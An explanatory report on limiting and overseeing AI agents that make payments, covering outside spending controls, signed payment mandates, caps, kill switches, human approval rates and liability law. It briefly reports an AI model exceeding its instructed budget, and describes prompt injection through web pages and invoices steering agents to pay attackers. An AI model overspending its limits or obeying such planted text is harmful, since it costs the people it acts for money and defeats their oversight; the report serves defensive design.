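A developer can instruct an agent never to spend more than $500, or can set the payment software to refuse anything above $500. A language model receives the instruction as text, just like the web pages and messages it reads later. In the bargaining experiment, GPT-4.1 was instructed to stay within its budget but exceeded it in about one negotiation in 46. Payment software only compares the amount with the limit, so nothing a seller writes can change the result.

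A limit enforced outside the agent has to apply at the first step that binds the principal. In purchasing, that step is often accepting an offer, well before any payment.

To send money, an agent must call a payment tool and supply a recipient and an amount. *Progent* (2025) describes a system that checks those calls against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the values the agent may supply. The system blocks any call that matches no rule, so the developer doesn't have to foresee every way the agent could go wrong.

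Progent can also have a language model write the rules and update them during a task, which brings back some of the uncertainty. If a company requires approval above $5,000 but the model writes $50,000, the software will enforce the $50,000 threshold. *NOMOS* (2026) argues that a separate program needs to check such rules before they take effect.

Limits on an agent's payment tool don't help if the agent has another route to the money. Millstone and Akidau warn in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) that an agent with a person's login can reach everything that person can, but without the habits that normally restrain them. A $500 cap on the payment tool won't stop a larger payment if the agent can open the company's online bank in a browser with the finance director's password.

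Millstone and Akidau, who work for the software company Redpanda, compared agents that had only instructions with agents subject to an outside check. They used four language models and imitations of two business systems. Even with the check, four answers contained a protected value that the agent had not received but had worked out from other information. This matters less for payments, because inferring information doesn't give an agent access to a bank account. However, the tests did not cover write controls in live systems or limits on totals over time, the controls a company needs most when its agent can pay.

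### Where the payee came from

A cap on the amount would still let an agent send a thief any sum below the cap. Some recent designs therefore also check where each value in a request came from. In *AgentCap* (2026), policy writers mark the user's instruction and selected fields in the company's own software as trusted, and free text that the agent retrieves as untrusted. The system can then allow a payment that the user asked for, but refuse it if the agent took the recipient from a document it read.

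*ToolFence* (2026) describes a system that sets an agent's limits before the agent reads any outside content. A separate language-model call, given only the user's task and the list of tools, writes the rules. When the agent later requests a payment, the recipient must match a value fixed in advance or come from a named field in a named source. The agent can choose freely only when the choice confers no authority, such as how to word a payment reference. The system also checks the stage of the work, so it could block payment for goods until the warehouse has recorded a delivery.

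Strict rules can stop agents from doing legitimate work. The tests in *NOMOS* used rules that let agents act only on people, accounts or other targets that the user had named. The agents' completion rate then fell by 8.3 percentage points on ordinary banking tasks and 5 points on travel tasks. With only 16 banking tasks and 20 travel tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The rate fell by 76 points in workplace messaging, because the agents often had to read to find out whom to contact.

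A rule that lets an agent pay only recipients the user has named would block every payment when a manager tells the agent to pay this week's invoices, because the manager doesn't name the suppliers. The company can get around this by marking its supplier file as trusted, but the check will then accept any wrong account number in the file.

### Signed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, has the merchant and the payment companies do part of the checking. It relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that stop matching if anyone alters the document. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase into a checkout mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate, which covers the money and goes to the payment companies.

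In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an agent buys a pair of gold trainers for $199 while the buyer is away:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, which set limits on a purchase it has yet to make. They allow one pair of these trainers, from one merchant, for at most $200.
2. A trusted screen, for instance in the buyer's wallet app, shows her the limits. No language model may run this screen. When she agrees, it signs the mandates, which include the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them.
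3. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the final checkout.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that exact checkout. Each contains a digital fingerprint of the merchant's signed document, so neither works for a different basket.
5. The merchant and the payment companies make their checks and complete the sale.

| Party | What it signs | What it must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The final checkout and a receipt | That the signatures are valid, that the mandate refers to its latest checkout, and that the goods fit the buyer's limits |
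| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet, and the card network if there is one | A receipt if it refuses | That the signatures are valid and that the amount, payee and date fit the limits, before it releases a payment token |
| Merchant's payment processor | A payment receipt | That the token covers this checkout |

If the buyer is present, she approves the final checkout and needs no open mandates. AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign for her if the other parties trust the provider. That signature shows only that the provider vouches for her consent, which is weaker proof than a signature made with her own key.

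AP2's *Payment Mandate* can limit the size of each payment, the payees, the payment methods, the dates, the payment frequency and the total spending. A mandate for 12 monthly payments of up to $100 allows up to $1,200, but a total budget of $1,000 would lower that maximum. Enforcing the budget requires someone to keep a running total, since no single payment shows how much the agent has already spent.

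The checkout mandate can also fix the quantity. If the bearings factory had signed a mandate for 400 bearings, a checkout for 4,000 would fail. But the agent drafts the mandate, so if it writes 4,000 there too, a person has to spot the error on the screen. The quantity rule requires an exact number, and the buyer can't yet spread one mandate over several orders. The rule therefore suits a one-off purchase, such as a pair of trainers, much better than an instruction to keep a production line supplied.

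AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model in the process as a potential attacker and is designed to limit the worst outcome. Within those limits, an agent can still make a bad purchase, such as a poor pair of trainers for $199.

Most of the above describes what the parties should do, and there is little evidence yet of how well it works. Google released version 0.2 of AP2, which added purchases with no person present, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes authentication standards. FIDO Alliance (2026) said in April that it would draw on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent to develop standards, so the final rules may differ from those described here.

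In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. They showed that a purchase can have valid signatures and still not reflect what the user wanted if someone has manipulated the information behind it. Their results apply to the design and a laboratory version of it, so they can't show how often a real shop or wallet would fail.

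### Tokens, separate accounts and caps

Card networks can limit which merchants an agent can pay and how much it can spend through the tokens that Visa and Mastercard announced in 2025. According to Davidovic and Tourpe, both companies' programmes also register agents and use signatures to distinguish them from malicious bots. If an agent misbehaves, the bank can cancel its token and leave the customer's card working. But a card network usually sees the merchant and the total, not the items, so it wouldn't detect an order for the wrong bearings.

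A separately funded account limits losses without rules about merchants or goods, because the agent can spend only the balance. Automatic top-ups weaken this limit. If a company puts $5,000 in an agent's account and refills it every night, a fault that lasts five days can cost $25,000. The account must also refuse overdrafts, and somebody should watch for outside deposits, like those that increased the balance of Lobstar Wilde's wallet.

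Caps on the size and rate of payments work best together. Limits of $500 per payment and 20 payments an hour hold spending to $10,000 an hour, but that allows $240,000 a day, so the company also needs a daily cap. Applying that cap to the previous 24 hours, rather than resetting it at midnight, prevents an agent from spending the full amount at 11:50 p.m. and again at 12:10 a.m.

The software also has to count each payment against the budget when the agent requests it. If it waits until the payment settles, 50 copies of an agent could each see that $100 remains and spend $5,000 between them.

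When an agent's spending is capped only per payee, adding a payee raises the total it can spend without changing any cap, so the increase is easy to miss. For example, if an agent may pay each of five suppliers up to $2,000 a week, adding a sixth raises its possible weekly spending from $10,000 to $12,000. The payments company Dakota therefore requires a ceiling on the total amount or number of payments before a customer can add a payee. Replacing a payee counts as an addition, because the new payee starts with an unused budget. Customers can always remove payees, since that only lowers what the agent may spend.

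### Payments of a few cents

Card fees make very small payments impractical. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives Stripe's standard American rate for online card payments as 2.9% plus 30 cents. The fee on a 41-cent payment, the average in Keyrock's count of agent transactions, would be about 31 cents.

x402 avoids this by using stablecoins. When an agent asks a website for a paid report, the site replies with a standard web code, 402, which means "payment required", and with machine-readable payment instructions. The agent pays and repeats its request. Many sellers rely on an outside service, called a facilitator, to verify the payment and settle it on a blockchain.

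The seller sets the price, so the buyer's protection has to come from the agent's wallet. Davidovic and Tourpe describe programmable wallets that can limit spending, restrict payees, slow down repeated payments and require approval for some payments. A $20 daily limit would stop an agent stuck in a loop, buying a 41-cent report every second, after 48 purchases, in less than a minute. The wallet or the agent's software would need a record of past purchases to detect that the reports were identical.

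Unlike AP2, x402 had early commercial users when Mao and colleagues compared the protocols at the start of 2026, but it was not yet a formal standard. They considered the Machine Payments Protocol, written by Stripe and the blockchain project Tempo, the most mature in operation. However, *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) describes the security of live x402 services, especially facilitators, as poorly understood. In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) found practical weaknesses that could leave sellers unpaid or buyers without what they had paid for.

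### An $18,000 parts order

Companies limited purchases long before they had agents, and most of those limits can run as fixed rules outside a model. Suppose a factory that uses about 200 valves a month needs 600 of them at $30 each, or $18,000 in total.

Before the order goes out, the purchasing software checks that the supplier is on the approved list, that the price is within 3% of the agreed $30, and that the department has enough budget left (in this case, $50,000). The software should set aside the order's $18,000 as soon as the agent places the order. If it waits for the invoice, the agent could commit the same money several times.

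If the agent orders 900 valves by mistake, the $27,000 order passes all of these checks, because the supplier and price are right and the department can afford it. It will also pass the three-way match, as the bearings order with the extra zero would. A quantity limit that holds any order for more than four months' use, or 800 valves, would catch it. That limit would still pass an order for 750, which would cost the factory $4,500 more than it needed to spend.

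The three-way match blocks payment of a false invoice for valves that the factory never ordered or received, because there is no purchase order or delivery record to compare it with. An invoice that copies a genuine order after the goods have arrived may pass the match, and the bank account is then the only sign that it is false.

The third problem is that someone has changed a supplier's account number in the factory's records, and the supplier's invoice is genuine. The quantities and prices agree, so the invoice passes the three-way match. The factory can catch the change by comparing the account with the one it last paid. If they differ, it can hold the payment and phone the supplier on a number it already had.

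| Check | 900 valves instead of 600 | Invoice for goods that never arrived | Genuine invoice, changed bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-supplier list | Missed | Caught if the supplier is unknown | Missed if the list has only names |
| Price tolerance | Missed | Missed if it quotes the right price | Missed |
| Budget check | Missed | Missed if the money is available | Missed |
| Limit of four months' use | Caught | Applies only to orders | Applies only to orders |
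| Three-way match | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Hold on changed accounts | Missed | Caught if it gives a new account | Caught |

A delay can give the factory time to stop a mistaken order that has passed the automatic checks. The factory could hold every order in a queue for two hours before sending it, or negotiate a contract that lets it cancel free of charge within 24 hours. It can set up a queue without the supplier's agreement, but the queue also delays urgent orders. Both measures help only if a person or another check reviews the order in the meantime.

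### Dividing the work between agents

A factory can restore segregation of duties by giving ordering, matching and payment to different agents. Each agent needs its own login, with permission for only its own step. If all three share a login, an agent that goes wrong at one step can still carry out the others. None of them should be able to change the supplier file, and the delivery record should come from a warehouse worker or a scanner.

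The agents should also pass each other as little free text as possible. If the agent that reads invoices writes a summary for the agent that pays them, a malicious instruction in an invoice may end up in the summary. If it passes only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, there is much less room for such an instruction.

Giving two agents separate logins doesn't make their checks independent. If a matching agent uses the ordering agent's demand forecast, it may accept a factory's order for 900 valves even if that forecast is wrong. For arithmetic and matching, a fixed rule is usually a better second check than another agent.

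Freight bookings need similar rules. Suppose a company normally pays $1,800 for a 400-mile journey and lets its agent book approved carriers at up to 10% more. The agent can accept a quote of $1,980 but needs approval to accept one of $2,100. The software can also check that the delivery is due during the warehouse's opening hours, which would prevent a common kind of waiting fee.

Carriers often add legitimate charges for waiting or extra stops, so their invoices differ from the original bookings. If the company automatically pays differences of up to $100, it avoids many pointless queries. But it would also automatically pay 200 invoices that were each $99 too high, which would cost it an extra $19,800. It therefore also needs a monthly limit on the total of these differences.

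For a broker that quotes prices, the most useful rule may be a limit on how old the data can be. The agent that underpriced 200 loads was using out-of-date rates. Software that blocked quotes when the rates were more than a few hours old would have stopped the error at the first load. A minimum profit margin would not have helped if the software had calculated the margin from the same rates.

### A cap on changed bank accounts

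In the supplier-file fault described earlier, 100 of a hypothetical company's 1,000 payments went to the wrong accounts in half a day. Those 100 payments totaled $400,000. The company recovered 70% of that money and lost the remaining $120,000.

Suppose the company caps payments to new or recently changed accounts at $100,000 a day. Then no more than $100,000 can go to the wrong accounts that day, and at the same recovery rate the company loses at most $30,000. The average payment is $4,000, so if no genuine payments count towards the cap, the agent reaches it after 25 wrong payments, or about 250 payments in all. That takes about an hour of the four-hour half-day, so if reaching the cap sets off an alarm, the company learns of the fault three hours sooner.

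The cap does not affect the other 900 payments. After it takes effect, the agent can still make the remaining 675 correct payments, worth $2.7 million, and only the 75 wrong ones have to wait.

The cap works only if the software can detect that an account has changed. Every account will appear correct if the software checks it against the corrupted supplier file, so it has to compare each one with a separate record of past payments. That comparison would still miss old account numbers restored from a backup after suppliers have stopped using them, because the company has paid those accounts before. It would also miss duplicate payments and wrong amounts sent to familiar accounts.

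The $100,000 cap also resets each day, so if nobody investigates for five days, $500,000 can go to the wrong accounts. At the same 70% recovery rate, the company loses $150,000 of that. A thief may leave nothing to recover, and then the company loses $100,000 on the first day alone.

The company needs its payment history to choose the amount. If it normally pays $40,000 a day to new and changed accounts, the $100,000 cap will rarely delay a genuine payment. If it normally pays $150,000, the cap will hold back $50,000 of genuine payments a day, and staff may soon start releasing them without checking them.

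### Stopping an agent

A kill switch is for stopping an agent when the other limits miss a fault. Outside an exchange, however, no single company can stop everything a purchasing agent has started with its suppliers, bank, card issuer and digital wallet.

Shutting down the agent's software does not stop payments already scheduled with the bank, or stop suppliers from shipping orders they have accepted. Another copy of the agent may also hold the same logins. The company therefore has to withdraw the agent's access to money at the bank, the card issuer and the wallet, and needs a list of open orders so that someone can try to cancel them.

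When permissions expire quickly, there are fewer to cancel. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the agent could reasonably have finished its task, and the mandates in the trainers example last one hour.

Davidovic and Tourpe support kill switches because payments are hard to reverse, but they warn that a badly designed one creates new risks. If a company relies on a single switch and it fails, the company has no way to stop the agent. An attacker could also use the switch to halt legitimate payments, or one shutdown could set off others. If a company pays its suppliers $8 million a day, a shutdown triggered by a false alarm could leave many of them short of cash.

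They recommend dividing control between several parts of the payment system, making clear who may use it, keeping records, and limiting each stop to the part that has failed. They also prefer graduated responses to an abrupt shutdown. For the company that makes 2,000 payments in an eight-hour day, these might look as follows:

| Response | What the agent can still do | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
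| Slow down | Make 50 payments an hour instead of 250 | Twice the usual number of rejected requests |
| Restrict | Pay only accounts that the company has paid before | The cap on changed accounts is reached |
| Pause | Prepare payments, which staff can release if urgent | Several suppliers report missing money |
| Withdraw access | Nothing | Signs that an outsider controls the agent |

Slowing an agent down is safe only if waiting does little harm. Supplier payments due next week can wait, but an agent halfway through a currency exchange may need to complete it, because stopping there could leave the company holding the wrong currency. The developer has to decide in advance which tasks the agent should finish and which it should abandon.

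The company should test the stop switch in the middle of a batch, since that is probably when it will be needed. If someone stops the agent after it has sent 800 of 2,000 payments, restarting the batch could pay those 800 suppliers twice. If each payment has a unique reference and the agent uses the same references when it restarts, the payment system can recognise and refuse the repeats.

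## How well human approval works

Holding an unusual payment or pausing an agent protects a company only if someone then reviews the transaction and makes a good decision. It is easy to count how often people approve an agent's proposals, but much harder to find out how many bad transactions they stop.

### Before, sometimes or afterwards

A person can approve every transaction, approve only the exceptions, or check the agent's work afterwards. The FSB's June draft calls the first arrangement "human-in-the-loop" and suggests it where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. Under "human-on-the-loop" oversight, a person steps in periodically or when something triggers an alert, such as a low confidence score. For highly autonomous agents, the draft describes "human-in-command" oversight, in which people set limits and leave individual decisions to the agent.

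If staff have to approve every transaction, they may stop paying attention. If they approve only exceptions, their review is only as good as the rule that picks the exceptions, because nobody looks at the rest. Checking payments afterwards is too late to stop the first wrong one but can prevent later ones. It works well for card purchases that a shop will refund, and badly for instant transfers.

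### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to read what she is approving, and information that didn't come from the agent. Suppose a factory's agent asks her to approve an order for 4,000 bearings and shows her its own forecast that the factory needs 4,000. The forecast doesn't help her check the order, because both numbers came from the agent. She could judge the request better if she also saw that the last order was for 400.

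People often need local knowledge to judge whether a purchase makes sense. The baristas in Stockholm knew that their café had no stove to cook eggs on, but an accountant at head office approving the same order would have seen only a small grocery bill.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse. The FSB's draft says that people who oversee AI need enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A clerk may have the authority to reject a payment but little incentive to do so if her manager counts how many she clears in an hour. The draft suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their decisions instead. Its list of common misconceptions about AI includes the belief that involving a human guarantees effective oversight.

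Psychologists have studied people in similar jobs outside finance. In simulated baggage screening, people miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare. In simulated cockpits, people with a mostly reliable warning system overlook faults it misses, even when their instruments show the faults. The FSB calls this kind of excessive trust automation bias. These experiments suggest that a reviewer may catch a smaller share of an agent's errors as the agent improves. They don't show what share of wrong payments a clerk would miss, because a clerk has different information and training, and more time per item, than a baggage screener.

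A company can measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some. Airports do this by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A finance department could add five wrong payments a day to the review queue and block them from going out even if someone approves them. After ten working days it would have 50 results. If reviewers caught 40, their true catch rate would probably be between about 67% and 89%. The rate might fall once the test ended, because the planted errors would make errors more common than usual and keep reviewers on their guard.

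### How often people say yes

The most detailed recent data on approvals come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks its user for permission before certain actions, such as running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users reject only 3% of these requests, but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

One explanation is that a person can judge a plan but may not be able to judge a request to run one command, because it shows only a fragment of the work. If this also applies to purchasing, a buyer would do better to approve one complete order than twenty steps leading up to it. But a user who rejects a plan hasn't necessarily caught an error. They may understand the plan and want something else.

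Many users stop answering the requests altogether. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking, and many of these rules permitted nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed.

An earlier Anthropic study, published in February 2026, found that new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which quotes Anthropic's description of a "steady accumulation of trust". Some of the increase may be because people who dislike giving an agent so much freedom stop using it long before their 750th session.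 The figures also don't show whether users' trust was justified.

A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Resilient Cyber gives an approval rate of 93% for Claude Code, and Anthropic's later figure implies 97%, but if 97% of the requests were harmless, users should have approved them. In the invented company, where 0.5% of payments are wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. At two minutes each, she could check 240 payments in an eight-hour day. On about 30% of days, none of the 240 would be wrong, and her record would be identical to that of a colleague who clicked "approve" without reading. The FSB's draft advises firms to investigate staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. If the agent is accurate, a firm could do that properly only by planting errors or examining many weeks of records.

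Software work may also be a poor guide to payments. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, so approving a request without checking it is often a reasonable risk. She is working on her own project and may find out within minutes that something has broken, while a clerk who approves a wrong payment may never find out. But checking payments may be the clerk's whole job, and a single payment can be large enough to make her careful. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise these numbers, since it was announcing that an automated classifier would by default do much of the screening that users had been doing by hand.

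### Sixty-seven hours a day

Checking all of the company's 2,000 daily payments at two minutes each takes about 67 hours, a full working day for more than eight people. Checking only the riskiest 5%, or 100 payments, would take one person about 3.3 hours.

That leaves 1,900 payments a day, worth about $7.6 million, that no one reviews. How much this matters depends on how well the company can identify risky payments. The table assumes that ten payments a day are wrong and that reviewers stop 80% of the wrong ones they see. The second row also assumes that six of the ten are among the payments the company ranks as riskiest.

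| Payments reviewed | Hours a day | Wrong payments seen | Wrong payments stopped | Wrong payments sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 67 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Riskiest 100 | 3.3 | 6 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Random 100 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 9.6 |

Reviewing only the riskiest 100 payments stops more than half as many errors as reviewing every payment, in a twentieth of the time. At the wages and losses assumed earlier, the other 63 hours of review would still save more than they cost, because they would stop 3.2 more wrong payments a day. This assumes reviewers are as accurate on the two-hundredth payment as on the tenth. If checking every payment lowered their catch rate from 80% to below about 69%, the company would be better off reviewing only the riskiest 100.

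A company is more likely to have a fixed number of reviewers than a fixed time per payment. Twenty hours of staff time a day allows 36 seconds for each of 2,000 payments, or 12 minutes for each of the riskiest 100. With 12 minutes, a reviewer can find the contract and phone the supplier instead of only comparing two numbers on a screen.

### The FSB's practice on human oversight

The FSB's draft lets firms choose how to oversee each use of AI according to its importance, risk and autonomy. For agents that move money, it suggests approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value. Firms could also deny agents access to payment systems, so that a person has to make the payment, and they should keep a record of every transaction. Under the draft, staff who didn't help build a system would monitor it after launch.

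The final guidance, published on 15 October, goes further. According to CNA, the guidance describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. A trigger might be a new payee, an amount above $10,000 or a payment that can't be reversed. Software outside the agent should enforce these triggers, as with spending limits.

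This is in some tension with the draft's warning that people can't monitor agents' decisions in real time once agents are widely used. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the draft as favouring human control of an agent's limits rather than human approval of each decision. The two positions are compatible if firms keep the triggers narrow, because a trigger that catches half of all payments would only halve the 67-hour problem.

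At one large bank, human approval applies to the fraud-blocking rules an AI agent proposes, not to individual payments. The bank already monitored more than 80 million signals a day, from card payments to activity in its app. The agent looks for suspicious patterns in real time, judges how serious they are, and then drafts a rule for the bank's fraud analysts to approve.

This makes much better use of the analysts' time, because one decision applies to many payments. It also makes each decision more consequential. At a bank that processes two million payments a day, a rule that wrongly blocked one in a thousand would stop 2,000 genuine payments a day. But the analysts can spend an hour on a rule and test it on last month's payments first, which gives them independent information that a clerk with a queue of invoices lacks.

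The FSB doesn't report how many proposed rules the analysts rejected or how many bad ones they approved. So the case shows that a large bank can organise approval this way, but it provides little evidence of how good the analysts are at it.

### When the exceptions arrive together

Davidovic and Tourpe recommend human approval for high-value and high-risk payments, but say it is not sufficient on its own, particularly when failures cluster or leave little time to react. The averages above don't show this problem. One reviewer can comfortably handle 100 exceptions a day, but a corrupted supplier file or a sudden market move could produce 600 in an hour. At two minutes each, those would take 20 hours to review. The reviewer would have to either rush when careful checking matters most or let the payments wait.

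Citing the Bank of England, Davidovic and Tourpe warn that delaying a payment for approval could increase liquidity risk, the danger of not having money available when it is due, and make hedges less effective. Suppose an agent proposes to buy €1 million at $1.10 to cover an invoice. If approval takes three hours and the euro rises to $1.11 in that time, the company pays $10,000 more. The euro could just as easily have fallen, but the purchase was meant to remove the exchange-rate risk, and the company continues to bear that risk until someone approves it.

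Davidovic and Tourpe conclude that automatic safeguards should reduce the need for people to intervene in real time. In the supplier-file fault, the daily cap on changed accounts described earlier would limit the loss no matter how overworked the reviewer was.

Criminals can also use AI to impersonate people authorized to approve large transactions, according to the FSB's draft. A voice on a phone or video call may be faked, so it is safer for a company to require approval through the person's own login.

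### Making approval work better

A threshold based on value alone misdirects the reviewer's time. A $5,000 card purchase from a familiar shop is fairly easy to reverse, while a $900 instant payment to a new payee may be impossible to recover. It would make sense to require approval for the instant payment and not the card purchase. The FSB and the IMF note both recommend approval above a set value, but neither gives measurements of how often reviewers catch bad transactions. In the Citigroup case, the trader overrode the warnings without reading them all, which is a reason to prefer automatic blocks to human confirmation.

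A second automated check can make the reviewer's job easier by sending her only the payments it flags. Suppose it flags 90% of the company's wrong payments and, by mistake, 2% of the correct ones. She then has about 49 payments to review each day, which takes her about 1.6 hours. Nine of them are wrong, or nearly one in five, compared with one in 200 before. If people do miss more when errors are rare, she should catch a larger share of these nine, but she won't see the tenth wrong payment because the check didn't flag it.

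The live trial in Anthropic's office shop suggests that a check running on the agent's own model may miss the same problems the agent misses. The Asian Banker, citing a May 2026 document by IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, reports that some financial regulators are experimenting with "AI as a judge", in which one AI system assesses another. These experiments are still under way and don't yet show whether the method works.

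Random sampling complements risk ranking because it can reveal a widespread fault after a reviewer checks only a few payments, provided she compares them with a record other than the supplier file. It also covers payments that the ranking has wrongly rated as low risk. If a fault affects one payment in ten, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one bad payment. Sampling is less effective for scattered errors. At an error rate of 0.5%, even a sample of 100 has only a 39% chance. These figures are calculated from the error rates and sample sizes, and assume that the reviewer recognises a bad payment when she sees one.

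A clearer approval screen would show how a transaction differs from normal. For example, "4,000 bearings, ten times the last order" would alert a reviewer to an unusual order that "4,000 bearings at £18" makes look routine, and it takes no longer to read. The FSB's draft also mentions confidence scores as an aid, but these would need testing first, because the scores that models gave in the Alpha Arena trading contest appeared unrelated to how well they traded. Claude Code users respond differently to plans than to single commands, which suggests that the form of a request matters, but plans and commands also differ in content, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the screen. A company could test that effect by giving half its reviewers each version of the screen, planting the same errors in both queues and counting how many each group stops.

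## Who is liable, and what supervisors require

When reviewers miss a bad transaction, or nobody reviews it, somebody has to bear the loss. Suppose a customer gives her AI agent her payment details and tells it to spend up to $500 on a sofa, but it buys one for $1,500. No thief was involved, the payment details were genuine, and the shop delivers what it advertised. Whether she can get any money back depends mostly on how the agent paid and where she lives.

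### American bank transfers and credit cards

Regulation E protects American consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts. If a thief steals a customer's debit card and she tells her bank within two business days of finding out, she loses at most $50. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if she gave her card or login to whoever made it. The regulation's official commentary gives the example of a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority she gave them. She is fully liable for those transfers until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make them.

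It wouldn't help the customer to argue that this exception doesn't apply because an AI agent isn't a person. A transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the customer started it, so if the agent is just her tool, she made the transfer herself. A law firm's article on Mondaq also treats disputes between customer and bank as largely settled. A customer who hands over her credentials is responsible for what follows, unless the bank broke its own security procedures or knew she had withdrawn permission.

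Prompt injection is a harder case. A criminal can hide text on a web page that makes a customer's trusted agent send him money, without ever obtaining her login. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the login by fraud, but it doesn't address a thief who manipulates the software that holds it.

Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But use is authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone is allowed to act for her. Giving a card to an agent that shops in her name probably creates apparent authority, even if she privately set a limit of $500.

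The cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. She can use this right if a sofa arrives in the wrong colour, but not if the right sofa arrives and she keeps it, because the shop charged the price her agent agreed to. Mondaq's article warns that buyers who dislike their agent's choice have an incentive to report it as a delivery failure. If the card issuer accepts the complaint, the merchant usually bears the loss, although it did nothing wrong.

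### Payments by American businesses

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has adopted, governs business payment orders and wire transfers. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a one-time code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. Under Citi's wire transfer terms, for example, the bank considers any request made with valid login details "duly authorized".

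Suppose a company tells its agent to pay no supplier more than $20,000, and the agent sends one $200,000. If the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, the company bears the loss. But Article 4A also requires the bank to follow any written agreement or instruction that restricts which payment orders it may accept. If the company has given the bank proper written notice of the $20,000 limit, the bank's software may block the payment. If the bank makes the payment anyway, the company has a strong case for a refund.

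### Payments in the UK and the EU

British and European banks must normally refund a payment that the customer did not consent to. The customer can lose at most £35 or €50, unless she acted fraudulently or failed, deliberately or through gross negligence, to protect her login details. The bank must prove that it authenticated the payment, and a record that someone used her login isn't always enough to prove that she consented.

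Most electronic payments also require strong customer authentication, which means at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a fingerprint. The customer must know the amount and the payee. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* describes some ways to fit agents into this system. A customer could authenticate once and let the agent use a token afterwards, or list certain shops as trusted payees. But according to the law firm Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), no current rule explicitly covers authentication initiated by anything other than a human.

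If a customer approved a token for up to £500 and her bank let the agent spend £1,500 with it, she has a good claim to a refund. If she gave the agent her password and access to the security codes on her phone, the bank can argue that she consented to the agent's payments or was grossly negligent. Solicitors Journal finds no specific guidance on who is liable when an agent orders too much, pays the wrong merchant or misreads its instructions.

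A British or European consumer may not need to win this argument, because she can cancel most online purchases from a business within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. She could return the sofa, though she may have to pay for transport. For ordinary goods, this right is probably the best legal protection a consumer has against an agent that chooses badly. It doesn't cover custom-made goods, fresh food or hotel bookings for fixed dates, and business buyers don't have it.

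Freshfields suggest that regulators might borrow from the UK's rules on scams in which criminals trick people into sending them money. In most cases, the customer's bank must reimburse her up to £85,000, and the receiving bank bears half the cost. But those rules protect victims of fraud, and a shop that fills an AI agent's mistaken order has not defrauded anyone. Applying them to every mistaken purchase would make banks cover losses from choices they had no part in.

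### Orders to buy shares

Regulation E does not cover transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker. If an agent with a $500 limit buys $1,500 of shares, the outcome depends on the customer's contract with her broker and ordinary agency law. If the order came through a connection she set up for the agent, the broker will usually have good grounds to hold her to the trade. She also has to object promptly, because if she waits to see whether the shares rise and objects only after they fall, the broker can argue that she accepted the trade.

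American brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade, but this duty generally doesn't apply when the customer's own agent sends an order the broker didn't recommend. A customer who connects ChatGPT to her brokerage account may therefore have a weaker claim against the broker than one who follows advice from the broker's own agent. Coinbase Advisor, as a registered investment adviser, has a fiduciary duty to put its clients' interests first, but a losing trade doesn't by itself prove a breach. The market access rule requires brokers to block some erroneous orders, but regulators enforce it and it doesn't provide for compensating customers.

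| How the agent paid | Who probably bears the extra cost | The customer's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer bank transfer | The customer | She had already told the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments |
| US credit card | The customer, or the merchant if she wins a dispute | She did not accept the goods, or they were not as agreed |
| US business payment | The company | The bank ignored a written limit |
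| UK or EU payment | The bank if she did not consent, otherwise the customer | The payment exceeded a limit the bank knew about |
| Brokerage order | The customer | The broker broke its contract or a duty attached to its advice |

### Claims against the company that provides the agent

A customer who can't recover her losses from her bank or the shop may still have a claim against the company that supplied the agent. Mondaq's article describes this as the real legal risk, because the payment statutes don't resolve it. Courts would have to decide each case by looking at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

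In one of its examples, an agent books a flight that meets every condition the user set, but leaves her one hour to change planes, clear customs and check in her bags again. She could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious, if unstated, condition. The provider could reply that she chose the cheapest fare and accepted the risks. Asking her to approve the itinerary would avoid the dispute but make the product less convenient.

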